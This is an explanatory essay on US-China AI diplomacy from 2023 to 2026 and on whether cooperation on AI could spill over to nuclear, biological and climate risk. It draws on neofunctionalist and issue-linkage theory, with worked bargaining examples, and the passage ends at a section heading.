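# Spillover, issue linkage and trust-building in AI diplomacy

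## The AI talks and the hope that they will help elsewhere

AI diplomacy is the official and unofficial contact through which governments try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence together. The most closely watched dialogue is between the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field. They agreed in November 2023 to talk about AI and met once in 2024. The talks then lapsed until the two countries' presidents took up the subject in 2026.

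The same two countries are also the world's largest emitters of greenhouse gases, hold two of its three largest nuclear arsenals, and depend on each other for early warning of new epidemics. One hope for the talks is therefore that officials who learn to work together on AI may find it easier to work together on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Scholars of international relations were debating such effects long before AI, in European coal and steel, trade, arms control and science.

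### The contacts since 2023

At their summit in San Francisco, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the two governments' first meeting specifically on the subject. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or new set of rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and complained about American restrictions on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. Both said they wanted to continue the talks.

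Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two months later Donald Trump returned to the White House. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts, from the Chinese side, that a second round of the US-China AI dialogue never reached the agenda after that. For most of 2025 and into 2026, the two governments' negotiations about AI were mainly about chips and computing power.

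The restart came with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the agreement on television. Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and criminals. Trump was less committal, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to propose them to a country he was racing.

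On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in China Daily. The Americans used those meetings to propose an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The summit, on 23–25 September, produced two agreements on AI: a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

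The governments use different names for the dialogue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", whereas the White House fact sheet uses "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not the older technical term for a system far more capable than any human.

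Nobody defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Within days, Michael Kratsios, Trump's director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November 2026, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They would also have a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents.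 He added that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that Bessent did not say whether the direct line was operational.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to address AI's safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he had been wary of new guardrails, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain or when anyone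 would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in writing after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

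Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Both governments had promised a "next" exchange for November, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. If a conversation between presidents counts, the two governments kept the promise. But press reports up to late November describe no working session of officials who know the subject, and they give no sign that the incident channel is in service.

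Trade work from the same summits moved faster than the AI talks. The presidents chartered a Board of Trade in May, it began work in late September, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). Slow, secret work on AI would look much like inaction from outside, so the comparison proves little about intentions. But it does show that a body the presidents agreed on in May could hold working sessions by November.

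At the end of November, a fourth meeting was due in December at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump was to host at his Doral resort near Miami. The only public sign of what the meeting might do about AI is that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, which makes new rules seem less likely.

### A pillar or a specialist channel

China and the United States sent different kinds of officials to Geneva in 2024. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles relations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. The science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry supported it. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, with senior officials who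 worked on AI safety and critical technologies.

Geopolitechs infers from this that Beijing saw the AI talks as a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialist channel for managing particular risks. This is one analyst's reading of a list of ministries, and neither government has described its purpose in those words. But the reading fits what each side does. Xi speaks of AI alongside narcotics, trade and migration, under the heading of a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability".

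If the AI talks are a pillar of the wider relationship, their success might steady talks on other dangers, but a quarrel over Taiwan might also derail them. A specialist channel has fewer connections to other issues, so it can more easily survive a bad year in the relationship, but its successes may not help elsewhere.

Bessent, who leads the American side in economic negotiations, has since also become the US representative for the AI dialogue, and the September exchanges on AI took place within trade consultations. Fudan University attributes this partly to the departure of the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, for an outside advisory role in March 2026, and partly to the trade teams already being in touch. The same American official is now responsible for AI risk, tariffs and farm purchases, which makes it easier to trade one issue against another than it was in 2024.

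### The question, and two things that resemble an answer

People disagree about whether cooperation on AI increases, reduces or has no effect on cooperation on nuclear, pandemic and climate risks. Here, *carry-over* means any causal effect, good or bad, that cooperation on one issue has on cooperation on another.

Carry-over is a causal effect. Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China agree to notify each other of missile launches. The carry-over from AI is the difference between what the two governments achieved on nuclear risk and what they would have achieved if the AI talks had never resumed. If they would have signed the same agreement anyway, the carry-over is zero, even if the negotiators speak warmly of their colleagues in the AI talks.

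AI talks can also make cooperation on other issues harder. Officials have limited time and presidents have limited political capital, and a leader who has defended one unpopular deal with Beijing may not want to defend a second. Cooperation on one issue is said to *crowd out* cooperation on another when it uses up the effort, attention or political capital available for it. The effect may vary by issue. AI talks might help with pandemics, where laboratory work increasingly involves software, and do nothing for the climate.

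"Cooperation" can mean that governments meet, that they reach agreements, or that they change what they do. So far, the AI talks have made more progress on meetings and agreements than on changing what governments do. A claim that the talks have helped on another issue is much weaker if the help was just one more meeting.

Two other patterns are easy to mistake for carry-over. One is a *common cause*. Leaders who want better relations in general tend to get results on several issues at once, without any one result necessarily causing the others. Xinhua's list of outcomes from the September 2026 summit, for example, includes the AI dialogue alongside a tariff arrangement covering 30 billion dollars of goods, joint drug investigations, a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme and the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication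 as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) correctly reported the AI channel and the military work together, as products of one summit.

The military contacts continued into the autumn. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air. These contacts increased alongside the AI talks, but the obvious explanation is the presidents' wish for calm. The Chinese navy said the Shanghai meeting was held to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officers had also met under the same maritime agreement in 2025, while the AI dialogue was at a standstill. Similar caution is needed before crediting the AI talks with the declaration that Trump,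 Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, which promised further talks on nuclear risks.

A common cause can also explain why several sets of talks fail together. If a crisis over Taiwan ended the AI dialogue and the military talks in the same week, the loss of one would not have caused the loss of the other. Carry-over can still occur alongside a common cause. When leaders already want better relations, the AI talks may improve them further, but this effect is hard to distinguish from the general thaw.

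The other pattern is *overlap*, where a single agreement belongs to two issues. The Lima statement of 2024 concerned both AI and nuclear weapons, and an understanding that people must take part in major military decisions concerns both AI and war. It would be wrong to count such an agreement once as AI cooperation and again as nuclear cooperation that resulted from it. Fudan University reports that many observers took the Lima statement as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend into wider strategic fields. The statement does not yet support that hope. It would begin to do so if the two governments later reached an agreement on nuclear forces that did not involve AI, and if there were reason to think the AI work had helped them reach it.

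### The terms and the competing views

In this literature, a *regime* is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that governs an issue. Nuclear non-proliferation has one, with a treaty and inspectors, and so does climate change. On AI, the United States and China have only a promise to talk, a channel not known to work, and an unwritten understanding about the military. For the AI talks to help elsewhere, this new and mostly bilateral contact would therefore have to affect older arrangements with many members.

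Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. *Track I* means official talks, such as the Geneva meeting. *Track II* means talks among private experts only, like those that Chinese and American AI researchers have held. *Track 1.5* includes both officials and private experts, with the officials usually attending in a personal capacity so that nothing they say binds their government.

Theorists disagree about whether carry-over happens and what would produce it. Neofunctionalists, who based their ideas on European integration, expect *spillover*, in which cooperation in one sector creates needs and interests that push governments to cooperate in others. The same pressures can also end in *spillback*, a retreat from what governments had already agreed. Bargaining theorists expect carry-over to come from *issue linkage*, in which governments settle two matters together so that each depends on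 the other, as Beijing does when it ties larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts. In *negative linkage*, a harsher form, a government withdraws cooperation on one matter to punish or press another state over a different one.

Theorists disagree about what trust is. Some see it as an estimate of the other side's motives, which only a *costly signal* can change, meaning an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Others believe in *relational trust*, a bond between people or groups that goes beyond any calculation of interests.

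Scholars of *regime interaction* look for the connection in institutions, where the rules, knowledge or results of one regime change how another works. Peter Haas and others who study *epistemic communities* look for it in networks of experts who advise governments and share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aims.

Advocates of *compartmentalization* want to keep issues separate, so that cooperation on each can continue whatever happens in the rest of the relationship. Bessent took a similar line when he said that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Others think that talks of any kind change little, because states cooperate when power and interest already incline them to. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, who took a similar view of the year's three summits,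 saying they had achieved Xi's goal, "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

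## The view that cooperation spreads from one sector to the next

The most developed argument that cooperation spreads comes from the study of western Europe after 1945. Six countries, several of them recent enemies, put their coal and steel under common management in 1952, and six years later they were building a common market. Some scholars at the time concluded that the first step had helped cause the second. If they were right, and if cooperation can spread the same way between rivals, a modest dialogue on AI testing could lead to further cooperation that its founders never planned.

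### From Mitrany to Haas

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, argued in the 1940s that governments should set aside their political quarrels and cooperate on specific practical needs. He distrusted grand plans for world order, and wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." Under his approach, *functionalism*, each international organisation's form would depend on its task. Rosenboim (2013) traces part of the idea to private business, which already cooperated across borders. Mitrany advised the consumer goods company Unilever, and he hoped that such cooperation would "make frontiers meaningless".

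In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), Philippe Schmitter, a political scientist who studied under Ernst Haas, summarises how Mitrany expected cooperation to spread. Experts would solve shared problems across borders, and the people who benefited would shift their loyalty to the organisations that served them. Each shift would make further cooperation easier, until people were more loyal to those organisations than to their national governments.

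Like Mitrany, Haas expected cooperation to grow gradually through technical work, but he disagreed about who would drive it. His 1958 book *The Uniting of Europe* studied the coal and steel experiment, and his 1964 book *Beyond the Nation-State* extended the argument to the International Labour Organization. Mitrany had counted on popular support. Haas looked instead to elites, such as business associations, trade unions, parties and officials (Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009). He also thought that an international organisation's staff would want more power and work to get it, whatever its founders had intended. Haas wrote about regions, whereas Mitrany had set no territorial limit.

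Haas assumed that everyone involved pursued their own interests. They could learn from experience that joint solutions served them better than national ones, even if they did not like each other or believe in a united Europe. In 1964 he described a style of bargaining that could grow out of this, in which governments avoid flat vetoes and look for compromises that enlarge what they have in common.

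### How one sector leads to another

Later scholars sorted the arguments of Haas and his colleague Leon Lindberg into three mechanisms. In one, *functional spillover*, governments cooperate to reach a goal, find that they cannot secure it without cooperating on something else, and then meet the same difficulty again. For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly if national transport policies hold up the movement of raw materials, so governments that want the market have a reason to coordinate transport, even if they did not want to at first.

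European border policy is a more recent example. Governments wanted people to move freely within the single market, which meant removing checks at internal borders. Each country would then depend on its neighbours to control the outer border, so governments began to cooperate on visas, asylum and policing. Nearly all of them believed this cooperation was necessary, though the practical need was perhaps weaker than they thought, since Europe's internal borders had always been porous. Niemann and Schmitter conclude that interdependence leads to further cooperation only if officials find the connection compelling and care about the original goal.

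*Political spillover* works through people whose interests or habits change. Haas concentrated on organised interests. When a European body starts to make the rules for steel, steel firms and unions begin to lobby it, find allies among their counterparts abroad and, if they benefit, ask for more European rule-making. Lindberg paid more attention to officials. He expected the thousands of national civil servants who met regularly in European committees to pick up shared habits of problem-solving. Later studies of these committees partly support him. They found a sense of common responsibility among members, though national institutions often remained the stronger influence on them.

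*Cultivated spillover* depends on a central body with its own staff and ambitions. In the Coal and Steel Community this was the High Authority, whose role the European Commission later took over. When governments bargain alone, they tend to settle for whatever the most reluctant of them will accept. A central body can mediate by offering each government something in a related field in return for a concession, which produces a larger deal for all of them. This is a form of issue linkage, which Haas revisited in a 1980 article. The Commission has enlarged cooperation this way in fields such as telecommunications, energy and air transport.

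Spillover has also failed, and one of its failures matters for AI. During the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, several governments could see benefits in giving the European Community authority over external trade in services. They refused partly because they anticipated spillover, expecting the Commission to use that authority to regulate services inside their own countries. The Commission was also divided at the time and had little support from business groups or powerful member states.

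### Coal and steel, and the army that France refused

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg formed the Coal and Steel Community. In March 1957 the same six governments signed the Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and Euratom, a community for atomic energy. They completed their customs union ahead of schedule and made progress on a common farm policy.

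Haas thought that coal and steel had helped cooperation spread to other sectors. *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (Rosamond, 2005) quotes his observation that national civil servants "constantly found it necessary" to harmonise their policies so that the integrated sectors could function, whether or not they were committed to European unity. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because officials who only wanted the steel market to work would have acted in the same way as officials who wanted a federation.

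Over the same years, though, the six governments tried and failed to cooperate on defence. In May 1952 they signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army, but the French National Assembly refused to take it forward in August 1954. The Coal and Steel Community had been at work for two years by then, and cooperation on steel had not made a shared army acceptable.

A neofunctionalist can reply that the steel trade did not require a common army, so there was no functional pressure to create one. The defence plan came from the Cold War and the question of German rearmament. Cooperation then spread along economic connections, and the Coal and Steel Community survived the plan's defeat. This reply is fair, but it narrows the claim a good deal. Under the narrower claim, cooperation on one subject spreads to another only if the first cannot work properly without the second, and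 success or goodwill alone may not be enough.

It is also uncertain how far the Coal and Steel Community led to wider economic integration. Dutch ministers had been proposing a customs union for the six since late 1952, only months after the High Authority opened, so the idea cannot have come from long experience with coal and steel. All six economies were growing and all six governments feared the Soviet Union, which might have led them to sign the Treaty of Rome anyway. The Community may have made agreement easier or quicker, but a single case is not enough to tell by how much. In 1971 the political scientist Joseph Nye raised the possibility that neofunctionalists had identified a real process that occurred only in Europe.

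### Other places the pressure can lead

Schmitter had studied attempts at integration in Latin America, which had not made the expected progress. He concluded that governments under pressure to revise their cooperation have several options, which he classified by whether governments cooperate on more subjects and whether they give joint institutions more authority. The table gives a hypothetical example from the AI talks for each of his main outcomes. The definition of retrenchment comes from his 1970 version of the theory.

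| Outcome | Range of subjects | Joint authority | What it could look like for the AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Greater | A joint body for testing AI models also takes on biological security |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | New dialogues open on biology and missiles, each under its own ministries |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater | Both governments accept a binding duty to report AI incidents |
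| Retrenchment | Narrower | Greater | The duty to report becomes binding, but covers only military AI |
| Spillback | Narrower, or unchanged | Reduced, or unchanged | Either government drops a subject or stops answering the incident channel |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Officials meet every year and the talks stay as they are |

Schmitter regards encapsulation as the normal result of international cooperation. An organisation does a limited job, its users grow content with the service, its small staff become attached to their procedures, and the organisation does not expand. He counts hundreds or even thousands of such arrangements, which are often useful.

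In Schmitter's model, governments that think they are getting a fair return from cooperation have no reason to change anything. Those that are moderately disappointed may extend cooperation into new areas to get a better return, while those that are badly disappointed tend to withdraw. An AI dialogue that ran smoothly would therefore be unlikely to produce spillover. Spillover would be more likely from a dialogue that both governments valued but that kept running into problems it could not solve.

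The United States and China also have no joint institution to which they could give more authority, so full spillover, in Schmitter's sense, would require them to create one first. Spill-around would be much easier, because they can open a dialogue on another subject without giving up any control. It is therefore the most that anyone could reasonably hope for from the AI talks in the next few years.

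### Hoffmann's objection and Haas's retreat

In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from the European Community's main decision-making body and paralysed it for months. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, took the crisis as evidence of a limit that Haas had missed. He argued that governments will trade away some control over welfare matters such as tariffs and farm prices, because a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) wrote that in *high politics*, meaning foreign policy, security and the use of force, "nobody wants to be fooled" and gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss on a vital issue.

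Supporters of integration had hoped to reduce sovereignty gradually, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann answered that even an artichoke has a heart, and that governments grow more watchful as the leaves come off. If he is right, spillover creates its own resistance, because governments scrutinize cooperation more closely as it approaches security. He also warned that disputes in high politics can "infect" welfare issues that had been going well.

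Hoffmann thought that large states would be especially hard to draw into wider cooperation. Small states have less high politics to protect, and common institutions shield them from stronger neighbours. He compared international officials facing the larger powers to Jonahs "trying to turn whales into jellyfish", with France in mind. The United States and China are far larger than France, and both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power. The subject that is supposed to start the process is therefore already close to the core of high politics.

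In 1968 Haas admitted that he had neglected national feeling and the influence of the wider world, though he added that Europe's early institutions had developed without a leader like de Gaulle. In 1975 he published an essay called *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. *Theorising European integration* (2024), a survey of the field, sees the essay as a response to de Gaulle and considers it premature, since functional processes continued, though in much longer starts and stops than Haas had expected. Rosamond thinks many readers have wrongly read the essay as declaring the theory dead. In his reading, Haas mainly regretted not allowing for changes in people's motives, which meant that interests that once favoured integration could give way to others that did not.

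The theory regained support with the single market programme of the mid-1980s. Large companies, organised in the European Round Table of Industrialists, lobbied for one set of rules to replace twelve national ones, much as Haas would have predicted. Other scholars then found functional pressure leading from the single market towards monetary union, social policy and energy. Later versions of the theory dropped the idea that spillover is automatic. Arne Niemann, for instance, treats integration as a contest between pressures to go further and forces that hold it back, such as attachment to sovereignty and opposition at home. *Ernst B. Haas and the Legacy of Neofunctionalism* (Schmitter, 2005) concludes that a revised version "may still be the best place to start" in explaining the European Union.

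These revisions make the theory harder to test, because a theory that allows for spillover, spillback and standstill can fit any result after the fact. Andrew Moravcsik, who believes that governments control the pace of integration, made roughly this complaint. Theorists can address it by saying beforehand which conditions should produce which outcome. Haas claimed one success of this sort. He and his colleagues had predicted that integration would not come readily to Latin America, because the region lacked the conditions that Europe had, and integration there did prove difficult.

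### The conditions among rival powers

Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo. By 1968 he had concluded that the theory could explain the rise of new political communities only among industrial economies with strong interest groups and parties, whose leaders competed for power under constitutional democracy. Nobody expects the United States and China to form a political community, so they may not need to meet every condition. But Haas included each condition because one of the theory's mechanisms depended on it.

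The AI talks have no High Authority, no secretariat and no neutral official with the standing to propose a larger bargain. Scott Bessent represents one of the parties. Without a central body, cultivated spillover cannot occur, and the American government's hostility to global governance of AI makes a new international body unlikely.

Organised interests exist on both sides, since American and Chinese AI companies have a great deal at stake. Political spillover, however, would require these companies to form common associations, press both governments for joint rules and gain from the result. This is difficult because they compete in a field that both governments see as strategic. China's political system makes it harder still, because the Communist Party does not allow business groups to organise and campaign independently of it. Pluralist politics is therefore present only on the American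 side, where companies can lobby Congress against their own government's policy.

Officials could still learn from one another, as Lindberg expected. According to Niemann, such learning takes time, and it suffers when negotiators distrust an important colleague or lack the expertise for a technical discussion, when the subject becomes politicised, or when ministries at home resist. The American and Chinese officials who handle AI held one formal meeting in 2024 and none in the two years that followed. They distrust each other's governments, and AI is as political as any subject in the relationship.

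The two countries come closest to meeting the condition of exchange, because they trade on an enormous scale. But American controls on chip exports restrict exchange in the sector where spillover would have to begin. Schmitter, drawing on work by Paul Pierson, also stresses how many subjects governments already manage together, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of subjects. Four subjects can be paired in six ways, and eight in twenty-eight. European governments have dozens of common policies that can interfere with one another, while the United States and China have very few.

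Europe also benefited from having a separate organisation, NATO, handle its external security, and members of the Community trusted one another not to use force. According to Schmitter, this made them less concerned about who gained more from a deal. American and Chinese planners, by contrast, have to consider a war over Taiwan, so an exchange on AI testing that made both countries safer could still look like a bad deal to the one that learned less from it.

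Most of the mechanisms for spreading cooperation are therefore missing. Only functional spillover remains. It can happen without trust or a central body, but two governments must want a result on AI badly enough and come to believe they cannot get it without cooperating on something else.

### A prediction that can fail

If only functional spillover is available, cooperation on AI should spread to the dangers that are technically connected to it. Biological security is one of the most closely connected. Bessent has spoken of a protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the two governments would need biologists to judge its answers and some agreement on which knowledge is dangerous. Restricting models would also achieve less if a terrorist could order dangerous DNA from a supplier that does not check its customers. Governments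 serious about keeping AI from helping terrorists would therefore have a reason to discuss rules for DNA suppliers, just as a common steel market gave governments a reason to discuss transport.

Nuclear command is similar. To make the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi issued in Lima more specific, or the later understanding between Trump and Xi on military operations, officials would have to discuss which steps a machine may perform in detecting an attack and ordering a response. That could lead them to discuss warning times and notice of missile launches, which matter with or without AI.

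Climate has a much weaker connection. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but the two governments can test models and report incidents without agreeing on anything about emissions. On this view, the AI talks should therefore affect biological security and nuclear command first, and climate last.

Hoffmann would expect a different order. Nuclear command is a vital interest, so he would expect governments to resist cooperation there however strong the technical reasons for it. Progress on biology but not on nuclear weapons would fit both accounts, because functional pressure could have spread cooperation until it reached a vital interest. Progress on nuclear command that began with practical problems in the AI talks would count against Hoffmann's argument.

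The order of events is weak evidence by itself, because an epidemic or a missile scare could produce the same sequence. There should also be evidence that officials working on AI met an obstacle, brought in colleagues from another field to deal with it, and ended up with an arrangement that covers more than AI. If new biological talks began before the AI negotiators had met any such obstacle, functional spillover would not explain them. If climate cooperation revived first, the presidents' general wish for better relations would be the more likely cause. If the AI negotiators met a problem they could not solve alone, and neither government looked for a way around it, the theory's basic assumption would be false by Schmitter's own standard.

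None of these tests can begin until the talks give the governments a task to work on together. For example, two governments must write a testing protocol before they can discover that it fails without help from biologists.

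## The view that bargains across issues make agreement possible

Bargaining theorists think two governments that disagree about missiles and about microchips may be able to settle both disputes together, even if the work on one has no bearing on the other. The governments only have to care about the two disputes to different degrees, and someone has to propose the trade. Neofunctionalists, by contrast, think cooperation spreads because governments cannot finish one task without starting another.

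Rivals can meet these conditions more easily than those for spillover, because they can make a trade without a central body or much goodwill. But if bargaining theorists are right, success in the AI dialogue will not by itself help on other issues.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over two issues. The numbers below are invented and show how much each government would gain or lose from an agreement.

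| Agreement | Worth to A | Worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Issue 2 alone | −1 | +4 | A refuses |
| Both together | +4 | +2 | Both accept |

Negotiators who took these issues one at a time would fail to agree on either. The package works because each government gives way on the issue it cares about less. If B lost 5 points on issue 1 instead of 2, the package would leave B worse off by 1 point, and B would refuse the package too.

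The economists Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this argument from the theory of exchange. They observed that most well-known proposals for linkage looked like attempts by a government with a strong position on one issue to get its way on others. For example, a government may threaten to walk out of AI talks unless it gets a tariff cut, and its rival may end up worse off than before. Tollison and Willett added a second motive for linking issues, which was to complete more agreements that benefited everyone.

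Ernst Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, examined why negotiators link particular issues. In *tactical* linkage, a negotiator joins intellectually unrelated issues to gain leverage. In *substantive* linkage, governments join issues because new knowledge about causes has convinced them that the issues belong together. Tying soybean purchases to AI incident reports would be tactical, while tying tests of AI models to rules for DNA suppliers would be substantive, since the danger from a model depends partly on what DNA a terrorist can order. Substantive linkage is close to functional spillover, except that it depends on what governments have learned.

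People can disagree about whether issues belong together. In the 1970s, governments negotiated a single treaty on the law of the sea that covered matters as different as fishing and seabed mining. Haas called this "premature" packaging and wrote that the issues were "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), calls his judgement "really wrong". In *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, the political scientist Poast (2013) considers it debatable whether governments could have written separate treaties on shipping, fishing and drilling. He counts a package as linkage only if governments could have negotiated its issues separately. By his test, the Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons was not linkage, because nobody could have split it into an AI agreement and a nuclear one.

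Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the agenda as something negotiators can change. Two governments can reach a deal only if at least one possible deal is better for both than no deal. The set of such deals is the *zone of possible agreement*. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, as in the table. It can also give all the gain to the stronger side, or destroy the zone. If B insisted on adding a third issue that left A 6 points worse off, A would reject the whole package, and removing that issue would make a deal possible again. *To Link or Not to Link?*, a study of bargaining over climate change, examines when governments add or drop issues and relates the choice to the effects of success and the losses from failure.

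Sebenius applied the same reasoning to the parties in a negotiation. If Washington wanted to offer China machines for making advanced chips, for example, it would need the Dutch government, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced of these machines. Including the Dutch would allow a larger offer but would also give another government the power to refuse.

A package can also fail because one side cannot keep its promise. Poast recounts that the Obama administration looked for countries to take prisoners from Guantánamo Bay. It told Slovenia to accept a prisoner if Slovenia wanted a meeting with the president, but the exchange never happened. Yemen's president asked how many dollars the United States would bring, but his government could not promise to hold the prisoners for more than a few weeks.

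### Using one issue to enforce another

Linkage may also help governments keep their promises. Many agreements resemble a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by cheating while the other complies, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. When the same two governments face the dilemma repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, showed that governments facing several such dilemmas at once can sometimes cooperate even on issues where cooperation would not be rational in isolation. When issues are linked, a government that cheats on one agreement risks losing the others as well.

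How well this works depends on the payoffs. In this invented example, the *reward* is what a government gets each year while both comply, the *temptation* is what it gets in the year it cheats, and the *punishment* is what it gets each year after cooperation has ended. The *discount factor*, which measures how much a government cares about the future, is 0.5, so next year's payoff counts half as much as this year's, and the following year's counts a quarter as much.

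A government will comply if complying forever is worth at least as much as cheating once and being punished forever after. With reward R, temptation T, punishment P and discount factor δ, R/(1 − δ) must be at least T + δP/(1 − δ). At a discount factor of 0.5, the value of complying is twice the reward, and the value of cheating is the temptation plus the punishment.

| Agreement | Reward | Temptation | Punishment | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Result |
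|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Fails |
| Nuclear alone | 5 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 7 | Holds |
| Both together | 8 | 13 | 2 | 16 | 15 | Holds |
| AI alone, with more temptation | 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 | Fails |
| Both together, with more temptation in AI | 8 | 15 | 2 | 16 | 17 | Fails |

The AI agreement falls 2 points short of holding by itself, while the nuclear agreement has 3 points to spare. If each government threatens to end both agreements when the other breaks either, the spare incentive in the nuclear agreement covers the shortfall in the AI agreement. This calculation adds together the gains from cheating on each agreement, because a government that expects to lose both for breaking either might as well break both at once.

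The same condition shows how patient the governments have to be. Their discount factor must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is about 0.67 for the AI agreement, 0.2 for the nuclear one and 0.45 for the two together. Governments with a discount factor of 0.5 are therefore too impatient for the AI agreement alone but patient enough for the pair.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, developed this argument for companies that meet in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. They also found that pooling identical markets doesn't help, because adding a second identical market doubles both what a company gains by cheating and what it loses. A shaky AI agreement therefore needs to be linked to one that both governments already have strong reasons to keep, since another agreement that is shaky in exactly the same way would add no support.

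Suppose a technical advance raises the temptation to cheat on the AI agreement from 7 to 9. The AI agreement now falls 4 points short, more than the 3 points the nuclear agreement has to spare. Cheating on both is therefore worth more than complying with both, and both agreements collapse. The nuclear agreement would have survived alone, because complying with it is worth 10 and cheating is worth 7, but it fails because the governments tied it to AI.

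Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, make this point in general terms and note that a casual reader of the theory might miss it. When only one issue can be saved, the two sides should separate the issues and save that one. Governments could do this, but each would have to recognise in time that the AI agreement could not be saved, and believe that the other had dropped its threat to end the nuclear one.

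Linking issues can also spread the damage from a mistake. Montez and colleagues describe earlier work by Thomas and Willig on *contagion*, in which one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated on one issue and retaliates on all of them. The harder it is to observe the other side's actions, the more likely contagion is to outweigh the benefit of linking. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what a company is training inside a data centre. A nuclear agreement that depended on good behaviour in AI would therefore be exposed to false alarms about AI.

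Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) extends the argument to domestic politics. A broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad, and vice versa. For instance, if Congress supported an AI agreement in return for tough controls on chips, a president who then relaxed the controls might lose the votes the agreement needed to survive.

### Evidence from alliances and trade

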